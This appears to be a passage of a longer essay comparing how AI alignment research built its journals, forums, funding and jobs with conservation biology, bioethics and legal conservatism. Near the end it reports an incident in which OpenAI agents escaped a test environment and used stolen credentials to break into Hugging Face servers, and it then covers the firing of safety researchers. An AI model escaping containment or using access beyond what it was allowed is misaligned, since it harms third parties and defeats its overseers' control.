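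Outsiders who want authority over that second question will find it harder to stay independent than bioethicists did. The commissions of the 1970s could draw on philosophers, theologians and lawyers whose careers had not depended on medicine. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, was founded by someone from a frontier lab and employs several other people from such labs. Paul Christiano, who started the organization from which METR grew, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments want such people because they understand the models well, but many learned the work at the companies whose judgment they now have to check.

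## Founding a society and a journal

Researchers who depend on companies for access and jobs can still judge one another's work by their own standards, usually through a journal. Its editors save readers time by choosing a few papers out of many. People who cannot assess the work themselves, such as judges and hiring committees, can take publication as a sign that experts have checked it. Young researchers get credit that universities count toward a job. Editors also decide in practice what the field covers, because they reject some kinds of work altogether. Conservation biologists and American bioethicists each had a journal within about two years of founding their first organization. AI alignment researchers went without one for about a decade and relied on web forums, preprints and conferences run by others.

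### From Ann Arbor to the first issue

During the Ann Arbor conference of May 1985, two committees, chaired by Jared Diamond and Peter Brussard, discussed whether conservation biologists needed a society and a journal. After hearing their reports on May 8, the participants approved an informal motion by acclamation. "I was asked to take it from there," Soulé recalled in the journal's first issue. According to the Society for Conservation Biology, its governors met in Washington in March 1986 and it filed articles of incorporation in California that April. The first issue of *Conservation Biology* came out in May 1987, with David Ehrenfeld as editor, and the society held its first annual meeting the next month in Bozeman, Montana.

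The first issue's 25 papers came from the Ann Arbor conference, so Ehrenfeld did not have to persuade strangers to send their best work to an unknown journal. But the papers appeared two years after the meeting, which is slow for a crisis discipline.

Some of the people Soulé recruited had not thought of themselves as conservation biologists. In *The Soul(é) of Conservation*, the ecologist Stuart Pimm recalls Soulé phoning to invite him to a meeting about conservation. When Pimm asked what that was, Soulé replied, "Well, whatever it is, you are doing it!" Pimm says he has described his work that way ever since the evening the society was formed.

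Pimm also credits Soulé with keeping the field broad. A colleague, Michael Gilpin, once remarked that the only theory behind conservation came from population genetics. Soulé knew that subject well, and the field might have become a branch of genetics or ecology. Instead, he defined it by its mission and welcomed any discipline that could help, including ethics. The first speaker in Ann Arbor was the philosopher Arne Naess. On weekends Pimm joined Soulé to survey animals in the canyons around San Diego. They wanted to learn which species disappear from an isolated canyon, why, and what happens to the others. Pimm thought no single discipline could supply all the ideas those questions needed.

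Pimm was a friend writing a tribute, so he may give Soulé too much credit. Soulé was also less welcoming to people who wanted to change the mission. Pimm writes that in 2013 the two of them met the head of a large conservation organization who was promoting a "new conservation" and bluntly told him to stop.

### What the first journal left out

A research journal was a poor way to reach the people who managed land and wrote laws. In February 1999 the society's governors held their first strategic planning session, which led to a magazine for conservation professionals. The magazine began in spring 2000, thirteen years after the journal, and presented tools, techniques and case studies in a form that practitioners and policymakers could use. The University of Washington now publishes it as *Anthropocene*.

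In 2000 the governors also approved seven regional sections, one for the seas and six for different parts of the world, which suggests they thought the society had paid too little attention to places outside North America. The society later launched two more journals, *Conservation Letters* in 2008 for short papers that bear on policy, and *Conservation Science and Practice* in 2019 mainly for applied work. Editors of selective journals look for results that interest readers everywhere, so they may reject a sound local study that would help one park manager. The new journals gave such work more room, though this may not have been the only reason for starting them.

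The society's structure made these additions easier. Its governors could start a magazine without asking the journal's editor to change what the journal accepted, and its members voted on plans, as they did in Brasília in 2005. Because the society owned the journal, it also had power over the editor, and in 2012 it dismissed one in a dispute over advocacy.

Bioethicists began with an institute instead. The philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center in 1969, and it began publishing the *Hastings Center Report* in 1971. The center's staff could choose subjects and commission articles without answering to a professional membership. They wrote for doctors, lawyers and officials as well as philosophers, so the *Report* reached some practitioners and officials from the start, whereas conservation biologists did not start a magazine for such readers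 until 2000. In 1979 the center started a second periodical, *IRB*, for people involved in reviewing research on human subjects.

Bioethics had no single general society until 1998, when three smaller groups merged to form the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities. By then bioethicists had long been advising hospitals and government commissions, so they evidently did not need a society-owned journal to gain authority. A journal run by an institute gives a few people great influence over what counts as a problem in the field, but bioethics had some protection because the Kennedy Institute and others were also publishing.

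### Forums and conferences in AI safety

Alignment researchers met mainly on a website. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, the site opened officially on October 29, 2018, and replaced a smaller forum from around 2015. Its builders said that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but they now expected an online forum to provide much faster and more thorough peer review. They also estimated that only 50 to 100 people were working in the field, few enough to hold one conversation.

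Only members, who joined by invitation or application, could post directly to the forum. Anyone else could write on LessWrong, and members could promote good posts and comments from there. Members' votes gave each contribution a score. This system did some of the filtering that a journal's editors do, and it gave unknown researchers a way to be noticed.

In a survey before the forum's launch, 34 invited researchers predicted how much they would write, for a total of about one post and three comments a day. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a guide to the forum written shortly before its third birthday, counted about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments by several hundred researchers, which is nearly two posts and eight comments a day. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) collected 2,138 items from the forum and 707 alignment papers from the main preprint server, where researchers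 post papers before peer review. Anyone who read only formal papers therefore missed much of the discussion. The forum's share of the research can't be calculated from these counts, because a forum post can be a few paragraphs long.

The forum was less useful for certification. A university hiring committee had no reason to know what a high score on it meant, and most of the voters belonged to the same small community.

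Machine learning conferences could provide that credit, because the leading conferences in computer science review full papers and carry the prestige that journals have in most other sciences. In 2026 a group of researchers measured how much AI safety work the three largest machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. They used a language model to sort all 55,794 accepted papers by title and abstract into AI safety, two neighboring subjects (truthfulness and reliability, and ethics and fairness) and general capabilities work. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety. The annual number rose from nine in 2019 to 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 figure did not yet include NeurIPS. AI safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 percent.

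The model was given only titles and abstracts, and the line between safety and neighboring subjects is blurry. As safety became popular, some authors may also have begun to describe ordinary work as safety research. But the share rose twenty-five-fold, which is too much for either problem to explain fully. The count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and forum posts, so it measures how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning rather than the size of the field.

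Most of the growth came from outside the established safety community. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a known safety organization or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers in 2026 whose full text was available. Thousands of machine learning researchers read papers from these conferences, and few would have subscribed to a small alignment journal.

But the conferences published far more on some subjects than on others. Interpretability accounted for 657 of the 2,328 papers, and methods of training models to behave well for another 457. Agent foundations, which uses mathematics and philosophy to study how any goal-directed system might reason, had only 27, and policy and governance had 26. These totals exclude papers that the conferences rejected or never received, but they would not have encouraged a theorist looking for somewhere to publish.

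### The Alignment Journal

*The Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026) announced on October 22, 2026 that a peer-reviewed journal for alignment research was open for submissions. Until then, only invited authors could submit. The physicist Jess Riedel and the statistician Dan MacKinlay had led the project as managing editors. In the comments on an earlier announcement, *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon*, one of the organizers had said that submissions would probably open in April at the earliest. After submissions opened, the journal's home page listed four papers under review, which needed nine reviewers in total and had three.

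The organizers saw problems with every venue where alignment researchers already published. Traditional journals are slow, and their editors often don't know the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences favor short-term gains in capability, and their reviewers are rushed. Workshops are not very selective, and their papers do little for an academic career. Preprints and forum posts appear immediately, but often only the most popular get a careful reading from experts. The hope in 2018 was that a forum would review work more thoroughly than a journal. A few posts did get deep scrutiny, but nobody was responsible for reading the rest.

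The journal's founders considered starting a conference, as is usual in machine learning, but decided against it because they wanted to publish work throughout the year and an annual meeting would have taken a lot of organizing. A conference can also recruit reviewers from the people who submit papers, but this was less useful to the founders because they wanted many reviewers from neighboring fields. The conservation biologists had instead started with a conference, and used it to gather both members and a first issue.

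Eight senior editors decide what the journal publishes. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT; Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematical alignment researcher formerly at MIRI; Andrew Saxe, a neuroscientist at University College London; and the philosopher Seth Lazar. Seven advisers, including Paul Christiano and the 2026 Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman, give strategic advice but do not normally handle papers. Another senior editor, Benjamin Van Roy, teaches at Stanford and leads a team at Google DeepMind, and at least three of the advisers work at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The journal therefore has some ties to the frontier labs, though university and non-profit researchers hold most of the editorial votes.

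The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools donations, provides most of the journal's first-year funding, with additional support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Principles of Intelligence, a non-profit that runs a research fellowship, is the journal's legal sponsor until it can become independent. A commenter asked what would happen if AI labs offered support in the hope of making certain kinds of paper more prestigious. One of the organizers replied that the risk of actual or apparent bias would probably outweigh the benefit. He thought individual employees were more likely to offer donations, and said he would consider them.

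The Alignment Journal has a narrow scope. Its editors say a submission should make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem, an impossibility proof or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong" would qualify. The editors also want negative results, including refutations of published work and attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the author can explain. They judge papers by correctness, insight, and whether the work is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. A good synthesis of existing ideas can meet these criteria without being strictly new.

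For now, the editors are unlikely to send papers for review if they are about human–AI interaction, cognitive science, security engineering, or the ethics, governance and social effects of AI. They also expect to reject several common kinds of paper without review, including new benchmarks, tests of what a model can or tends to do that make no theoretical advance, and descriptions of something found inside a model that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. These rules exclude much of the safety research that the big conferences publish. This is partly deliberate, because the organizers wanted to serve authors whom the conferences neglected.

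Readers of the early announcement argued over the name. One commenter thought "theoretical AI safety" was more accurate, because much of the intended work concerned systems that might be safe for reasons other than having human values. Another thought most of the key questions were philosophical and asked whether speculative philosophy would be welcome. The published scope includes moral philosophy and decision theory, but agenda-setting essays need a strong technical or conceptual contribution. A third said the announcement was written as if readers shared the LessWrong worldview, which might put off other academics. An organizer replied that this was just how they tended to talk, and promised to work on it.

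### Paying reviewers and publishing their views

Reviewers at most journals work unpaid and anonymously, and few people notice if they do it badly. The organizers of the Alignment Journal see this as the main reason why good review is scarce, and they decided to pay for it. Their plans for the Alignment Journal include a trial schedule with four parts:

- a base payment of $100 plus $20 for each page, not counting appendices
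- double the base for an excellent review
- $100 for each week that the review arrives before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing a public summary of the review

The base payment for reviewing a 20-page paper is $500, made up of $100 plus $20 per page. A reviewer who submits a standard review one week early earns another $100, for a total of $600. A reviewer who submits an excellent review two weeks early and is chosen to write the summary earns $1,500, which is double the base payment plus $200 for being early and $300 for the summary.

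Whether the pay favors care or speed depends on the length of the paper. For a 20-page paper, excellence adds $500, so an excellent review on the deadline earns $1,000, while a standard one sent back the same day earns about $900. For a five-page paper, the base is only $200, and a standard review two weeks early earns $400, the same as an excellent one on time. An excellent review of a 60-page paper would earn $2,600 before any bonus, above the $500 to $2,000 that the organizers had in mind, so they proposed capping the number of pages that count toward the payment.

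They expected to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers and compared this with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce. Review would therefore add 1.5 to 6 percent to the cost of a paper.

They had tried a simpler version at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on the mathematics of alignment, which offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 more for the summary. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer authors afterward. The trial is weak evidence that payment works, because the organizers could not tell whether the money or the conference deadline had made the reports prompt. When they described the trial, they had also not yet paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of the scheme.

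The organizers also listed risks of paying reviewers. Editors might reward their friends, or reviewers might suspect that favorable reviews earn more than critical ones. Outsiders might see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. Many government employees and some foreign students cannot accept payment, so the plan lets them direct it to a charity. The journal opened with paid reviewing and a bonus for early reports, though its home page gives no amounts.

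The public summary, first called a "reviewer abstract", appears beside the authors' abstract. One reviewer writes it to help readers decide whether to read the paper. The summary describes the paper's weaknesses but gives no overall grade. Authors can ask for changes to the summary, and they can withdraw the paper if they still object.

In one example from ODYSSEY, Daniel Herrmann reviewed a paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory, a proposed rule for rational choice. He explained that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic". He thought the main contribution was a clearer definition of a fair decision problem. Readers would have learned none of this from an ordinary acceptance. But only published papers get such a summary, so a reviewer who gets a good paper wrongly rejected never has to defend that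 judgment in public.

Language models may soon do much of this work far more cheaply. According to the Alignment Journal's plans for AI, a large conference, AAAI-26, gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI-written review, at less than a dollar a paper. In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, and detecting technical errors was among those with the widest gaps. The AI reviews were weaker at judging whether a paper was new or important, and only 13.8 percent of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. Models have improved since then, so the weakness may already be smaller. If a model can find a broken proof for a dollar, the main reasons to pay people $3,000 are their judgment of importance and the possibility that outsiders may trust a paper more when named experts vouch for it.

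The editors allow authors and reviewers to use AI freely. They plan to use it themselves to find possible reviewers and to flag mistakes that an editor can check. Reviewers would see any AI report only after sending in their own, so that it would not influence their first reading.

### What starting late and starting narrow may cost

The decade without a journal seems to have hurt theorists the most. An experimenter with a good interpretability result could submit it to NeurIPS, but someone working on the foundations of rational choice often had only the forum. The writer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. Yudkowsky suggested that an agent that follows a sound decision theory should have no reason to replace it with another. According to Demski, the first published proofs that Dai's theory can meet this standard appeared in 2025. The mathematics is hard, and a journal would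 not have guaranteed faster results, but during those years a young academic working on the problem had little chance of a publication that a university would count.

It is less clear that the whole field would have gained from an earlier start. With 50 to 100 researchers in 2018, an alignment journal would have had trouble finding reviewers who were not the authors' friends, rivals or employers. The conservation biologists of 1985 could draw on established departments of ecology and genetics. An early journal might also have drawn safety papers away from the big conferences, where other machine learning researchers came across them. Those researchers later wrote most of the safety papers, and some might never have taken an interest otherwise. Waiting may have helped experimental work while it held back theoretical work.

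The narrow scope makes practical sense, because eight editors cannot competently judge everything from learning theory to labor law, and a new journal that publishes weak papers in unfamiliar subjects will not earn much trust. The editors have said the scope will grow with the board. The excluded subjects also have other outlets, and more are appearing. Weinberg (2026), in *New*, a notice on the philosophy site *Daily Nous*, reports that Lazar is also the executive editor of a new annual volume and conference on the philosophy of AI and computing. Lazar hopes it will help philosophers who have had to work on AI "without a real community around them".

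Soulé nevertheless admitted any discipline that served the mission, whereas the Alignment Journal's editors have begun with a method, theory, and set aside much of the work on ethics and governance. AI safety and AI ethics researchers already rarely write papers together. A paper that combined a proof about oversight with a proposal for regulation would probably have to drop the proposal to be published there.

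Losing tests of particular AI systems is harder to make up for. A government deciding whether to allow a model's release needs to know how that model behaves, even if the finding will be worthless in a year. The editors welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in frontier systems, but their rules would probably exclude a careful test that makes no wider theoretical claim. A permanent archive may be the wrong place for such short-lived results. But without another venue, the main accounts of how a new model behaves will often come from the company that sells it, and independent reviewers will have the least influence where commercial pressure is strongest.

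The journal is not meant for officials either. When a commenter suggested short summaries for journalists, one of the organizers answered that the main audience was other researchers and that popular coverage was not a goal. Conservation biologists began in much the same way, and their society took fifteen years to produce a magazine for practitioners. A similar delay would do far more harm in AI, where a regulator may face several generations of models in two years.

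The Alignment Journal has no members who could press for such a change, and its senior editors appoint and remove one another. Its organizers have promised to keep it going only if researchers find it useful, and to publish figures on how fast it reviews papers, how much work reviewers do and how satisfied authors are. Those figures could all look excellent even if people whose work falls outside the journal's scope publish elsewhere or give up, because the figures don't include authors who never submit.

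## Who pays for the field and who employs its researchers

Donors pay the Alignment Journal's reviewers and fund much of the AI safety research done outside companies. Frontier labs employ many of the other researchers. Bioethics also began with money from a few foundations, and drug companies became donors later. Conservation biologists had more kinds of employer, which gave them some protection if one employer disapproved of their work.

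### What early money bought in bioethics

The Rockefeller Foundation provided much of the Hastings Center's initial funding, and other philanthropists helped support it as it grew during the 1970s. The center hired researchers, held workshops, hosted visiting scholars and published its *Report*. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute, which opened at Georgetown University in 1971 and within three years had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its staff built a large research library, edited an encyclopedia and a bibliography of bioethics, and produced television programs. In 1972 the same foundation funded a medical ethics program at Harvard's School of Public Health, and a year later it funded the first full medical ethics program at a medical school, at the University of Wisconsin. The Russell Sage Foundation backed a smaller early organization, the Society for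 Health and Human Values. The field also received public money from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency.

In Open Philanthropy's case studies, Muehlhauser estimated that all this cost $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The money was probably best spent on people's time. Scholars the Kennedy Institute hired early on wrote the Belmont Report and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. The library and encyclopedia also gave newcomers from law or theology a place to start.

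It is much harder to say what would have happened without the donors. The federal commission that issued the Belmont Report would still have needed advisers, and might have found them in law schools and seminaries. The National Endowment might also have replaced some of the private grants. Muehlhauser thought the donors had done most of the obvious things and then "got lucky" in how much came of it. He could not find out whether the foundations had designed the programs or had mostly approved good proposals from others, so a donor who wants to copy them doesn't know whether to design programs or wait for proposals.

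### Conservation biology's mix of employers

Many conservation biologists already had jobs at universities, zoos and public agencies, so they depended less on founding donors. Charities such as the Nature Conservancy, which buys and manages land, also needed biologists.

The David H. Smith fellowships began at the Nature Conservancy in the late 1990s, and the Society for Conservation Biology later took over running them. Each fellow spends two years after a doctorate on a research project they designed, with one mentor at a university and another at an organization that does conservation work. The second mentor can tell the fellow early whether a land manager could use the results.

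BlueDot Impact, a training organization, offers grants of up to $200,000 to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. These grants do not create permanent jobs in universities or public agencies, and many recipients will later need a job at a lab or a donor-funded organization.

According to Open Philanthropy, the wider environmental movement grew mostly through a large network of small donors, many of whom gained nothing financially from the wilderness they paid to protect. This was another advantage, because no single donor to a charity funded this way can end a research program by withdrawing support. But small donors need a cause they can picture, and a forest or a whale is easier to picture than a method for checking an AI model's reasoning.

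### The Horowitz Report

Few funders have criticized their own strategy as thoroughly as the donors to the American conservative legal movement. Their first public interest law firms were organized by region and stayed close to local businessmen, who generally dropped their free-market principles when government intervention helped their own companies. The firms slowed some liberal causes but had little agenda of their own.

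In 1980 Michael Horowitz criticized nearly all of this in a report for one of the donors, the Scaife Foundation. He wanted the movement to organize by issue, move most of its work to the Washington area, and compete with liberals in universities. He also wanted it to depend less on business, because he thought that dependence made its ideas incoherent and lost it the moral high ground. He advised against activities that were easy to count but achieved little, such as filing amicus briefs (arguments that outsiders submit to a court).

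The report circulated widely among conservative donors and activists. Many foundations withdrew money from the activities Horowitz had criticized, and by the 1990s they had moved it to groups that worked as he recommended. One was the Federalist Society, which conservative law students had founded in the early 1980s to hold debates and build a professional network. Others were new law firms such as the Institute for Justice, which brought important cases before the Supreme Court and won some. The first firms had spent millions of dollars with far less success.

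The new strategy probably deserves some of the credit, but Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush had also appointed many conservative judges by then, so the later firms argued before friendlier courts. It is easier to establish that the donors stopped funding the earlier organizations after reading a harsh account of them.

Teles, the movement's historian, concluded from this that change came mostly from new organizations, and that the old ones followed late or never. He also found that successful donors spread their money across projects and learned from the results, but relied more on personal judgment of the people they funded than on numerical targets. Relying on personal judgment suited a goal as vague as changing legal opinion. It would be riskier in AI safety, where funders and researchers often belong to the same small community and a donor's trusted contacts may all share a mistaken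 assumption.

### How money and official status can produce capture

Capture is a field's loss of independence when it comes to serve those it is meant to scrutinize. Bioethicists began to argue seriously about capture when drug and biotechnology companies hired some of them as consultants and gave money to their centers. Carl Elliott, a physician and philosopher at the University of Minnesota, attacked the practice in his 2001 essay *Pharma Buys a Conscience*. He argued that a company can gain respectability from paid ethicists whether or not it takes their advice, and that consultants who want another contract have a reason to be agreeable. The drug company Eli Lilly had already stopped donating to the Hastings Center after the center's journal, the *Hastings Center Report*, published criticism of Lilly's antidepressant Prozac.

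Other bioethicists replied that drug companies make decisions affecting millions of patients, and that refusing to advise them would not improve those decisions. A task force from two professional societies concluded in 2002 that such consulting could be legitimate if the consultants disclosed it and protected their independence. Disclosure helps readers judge published articles but does nothing about the articles a center never commissions for fear of losing a donor. The Prozac case partly supports both sides. The company punished criticism, but the *Report* had printed it anyway, and the center survived because it had other donors.

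Government money raises a related problem. The US agencies in charge of the Human Genome Project, which set out to read all human DNA, reserved 3 percent of its budget, and later 5 percent, for research on ethical, legal and social questions. This gave bioethicists reliable funding that the agencies could not easily cut when sequencing ran over budget. But the agencies also ran the ethics program, which had no power to slow the project. Its grants paid mainly for studies of the project's consequences.

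*Anything new under the sun?* (Casiraghi 2023) argues that official ethics bodies have often served to legitimate research programs. Its main example is from Europe in the early 1990s, when the European Commission wanted to industrialize farming further and many citizens worried about the environmental risks. Officials described those risks in language that left out value judgments. In 1991 the Commission linked ethics to the need to avoid confusion in public debate. Later that year it set up a six-member group of scientists, lawyers, philosophers and theologians to advise on biotechnology. The group also helped the Commission deal with disagreements among member states, since Germans opposed some genetic engineering more than the British did.

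A Green member of the European Parliament reported in 1992 that many public-interest groups regarded the committee as "a tranquilizer pill for public opinion". Parliament later complained that the committee paid too much attention to the interests of research and too little to the effects on society, and that nobody had consulted Parliament about the members. In 1997 the Commission replaced the committee with one that covered all of science and technology. Lawmakers then had to consider the new committee's opinion whenever a directive touched on values.

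Casiraghi sees the same risk in the expert groups that European institutions have set up for AI. The history convincingly explains why officials wanted ethics committees, but their motives do not determine what the committees advise. A group set up to calm the public might still block something. To show that it was captured, we would need to know how often it opposed what the Commission wanted and whether the Commission then gave way.

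### Who funds AI safety in 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen main funders and what each gave or expects to give. Many of the figures are best guesses from public information, and some money appears twice because one funder passed it to another.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
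| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for about 54 percent of the expected total for 2026, down from about 72 percent in 2025. The 2025 share is slightly too high because there is no figure for Astralis that year. Much of the apparent decline depends on an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. As of November 1, the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants. Without the $250 million, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be about 62 percent.

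Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives slightly different totals because it counts only technical AI safety, security and field-building. By that count, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant is at least eight times what Muehlhauser thought early bioethics had cost, without adjusting for inflation.

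Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune began with Facebook, but other donors are becoming more important. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025 across all its causes, more than double the year before.

Some apparent alternatives to Coefficient also draw on Moskovitz's fortune. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to distribute the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million in its main 2026 round. Both men also contributed to Lightcone Commons, where evaluators recommend grants on behalf of several donors.

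Governments and companies contribute too. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and private philanthropists. In the United States, the research agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which offers universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years. Manifund's main list excludes these contributions and what labs and governments spend on their own staff, so Coefficient's share of all AI safety spending must be smaller than 54 percent.

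Some funders have policies to protect their independence. Astralis accepts no money from governments, major AI companies or those companies' employees. Coefficient sometimes invests in AI companies, but by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. This is stricter than the disclosure rule that the bioethicists' task force recommended.

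### Depending on one large donor

Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, compares Coefficient to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. He suggests judging how concentrated funding is by whether another funder could take over as a grantee's main supporter if the first one left. He thinks many of Coefficient's grantees have no such alternative.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is an example of what he means. Coefficient agreed to give it $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave over the previous four. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, about a third of that sum. Replacing that $22.7 million would take more than half of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's expected budget for the year.

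A dominant funder can influence research without issuing instructions. Lewars reports sitting in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" One program officer's mistake can also close an organization that deserved to survive. He adds that a scandal or financial loss at one institution would hurt everybody at once. He recalls the damage when the FTX Foundation collapsed, though it supplied only a small part of the money. The foundation belonged to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in 2022.

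Lewars also presents the case against his view. New foundations would compete for the same scarce grantmakers, might hire people who all think alike, and would probably choose worse grants at first. The objection he takes most seriously is the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten funders each consider a harmful project, and nine see the danger. If any one of them can pay for it alone, the most optimistic funder decides the outcome, so adding funders makes the project more likely to go ahead. Lewars answers that this is an argument for a handful of large funders who consult each other, and that a lone funder has nobody to talk it out of a mistake. He acknowledges that he would benefit from the change he recommends, because he runs an advisory firm for donors and a small fund.

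No single foundation supported all of early bioethics, and the Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute had different founding donors, so an idea that one foundation disliked could still get support elsewhere.

A single large funder can act quickly in an emergency. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute 12 days after first speaking with its founder, Jacob Tsimerman. The institute will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A committee of several foundations would have had trouble acting as quickly. But if two people can commit millions of dollars, the field depends heavily on their judgment, and faster approval leaves less time for anyone to object.

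Funders have also begun to enforce standards for what grantees say in public. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation over the recipient's public statements, which it called objectionable and contrary to its values. The organization that runs the fund's grant process says it does not want to support people who spread messages that advocate violence, or work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Most donors would probably accept the rule about violence, but the rule about inflaming debate is harder to apply fairly, because a true and alarming finding may also do that.

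Funding may soon become less concentrated, because employees and founders of AI companies have become rich. Lewars mentions a potential windfall of more than $37 billion. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient's AI teams, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that very few people can find and check projects for them. This money would make the field less dependent on Tuna and Moskovitz but tie it more closely to the industry. A donor whose wealth is in Anthropic shares may sincerely want AI to be safe and still find it hard to fund a campaign that would halve the company's value. Muehlhauser saw a similar pattern when he studied neoliberalism, the free-market intellectual movement, which he suspected succeeded largely because its ideas favored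 big business and wealthy people, who paid to spread them.

No AI safety funder appears to have published anything like the Horowitz Report, which examined whether the organizations receiving money were useful and told donors to stop supporting many of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's organizers admitted in September 2026 that their new process had confused people, delayed decisions and left some recommended applications without funding. Coefficient has described at length how it made its own grants larger and faster. Both accounts are about the grantmaking process rather than the usefulness of the organizations funded.

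### The labs as employers

Frontier labs employ a large part of the field, but only a small part of their staff works on safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff at four labs, or 3.4 percent of a workforce of more than 11,000. OpenAI had about 200 of them, and xAI had two or three.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the whole field had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers, about 600 of them technical. If both estimates are roughly right, the four labs employ about a third of the field and perhaps more than half of its technical researchers. But the estimates are hard to combine because they date from different years and may define safety work differently. The growth analysis also acknowledged that it might undercount staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

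The labs can offer high salaries, large amounts of computing power and access to unreleased models, which universities mostly cannot. Coefficient has encouraged its grantees to budget for more computing power and higher pay so they can compete. It has also invited lab employees to leave and start their own organizations, offering grants of $200,000 to more than $200 million.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

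In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the company's own investigation. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on October 1.

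OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust its work required. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the company's later statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. OpenAI did not publicly specify the violations.

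The researchers gave their side on October 8, in a letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say that they never knowingly went beyond what their jobs required. Each tells a different story:

- Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak says that OpenAI objected to the way he communicated with METR, and that it told him so only verbally. The letter says OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation while he worked on it.
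- Mikita Balesni was trying to get several companies to preserve monitorability, meaning the ability to follow what a model is doing, for instance by reading its written reasoning. The letter says Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material, and kept managers informed.
- Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. The letter says Wang asked the company to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

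The three deny leaking a story about one of OpenAI's models to the press. They also say the company never raised with them a rumored allegation about a memo to its board.

Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt. OpenAI's public statements left this out. Greenblatt then worked at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety lab, and had helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident from outside. Disappearing messages can hide a breach of confidentiality, but many people routinely use them to protect sensitive conversations, so they prove little about what the researchers said. The researchers say they gave no confidential information to anyone outside the company.

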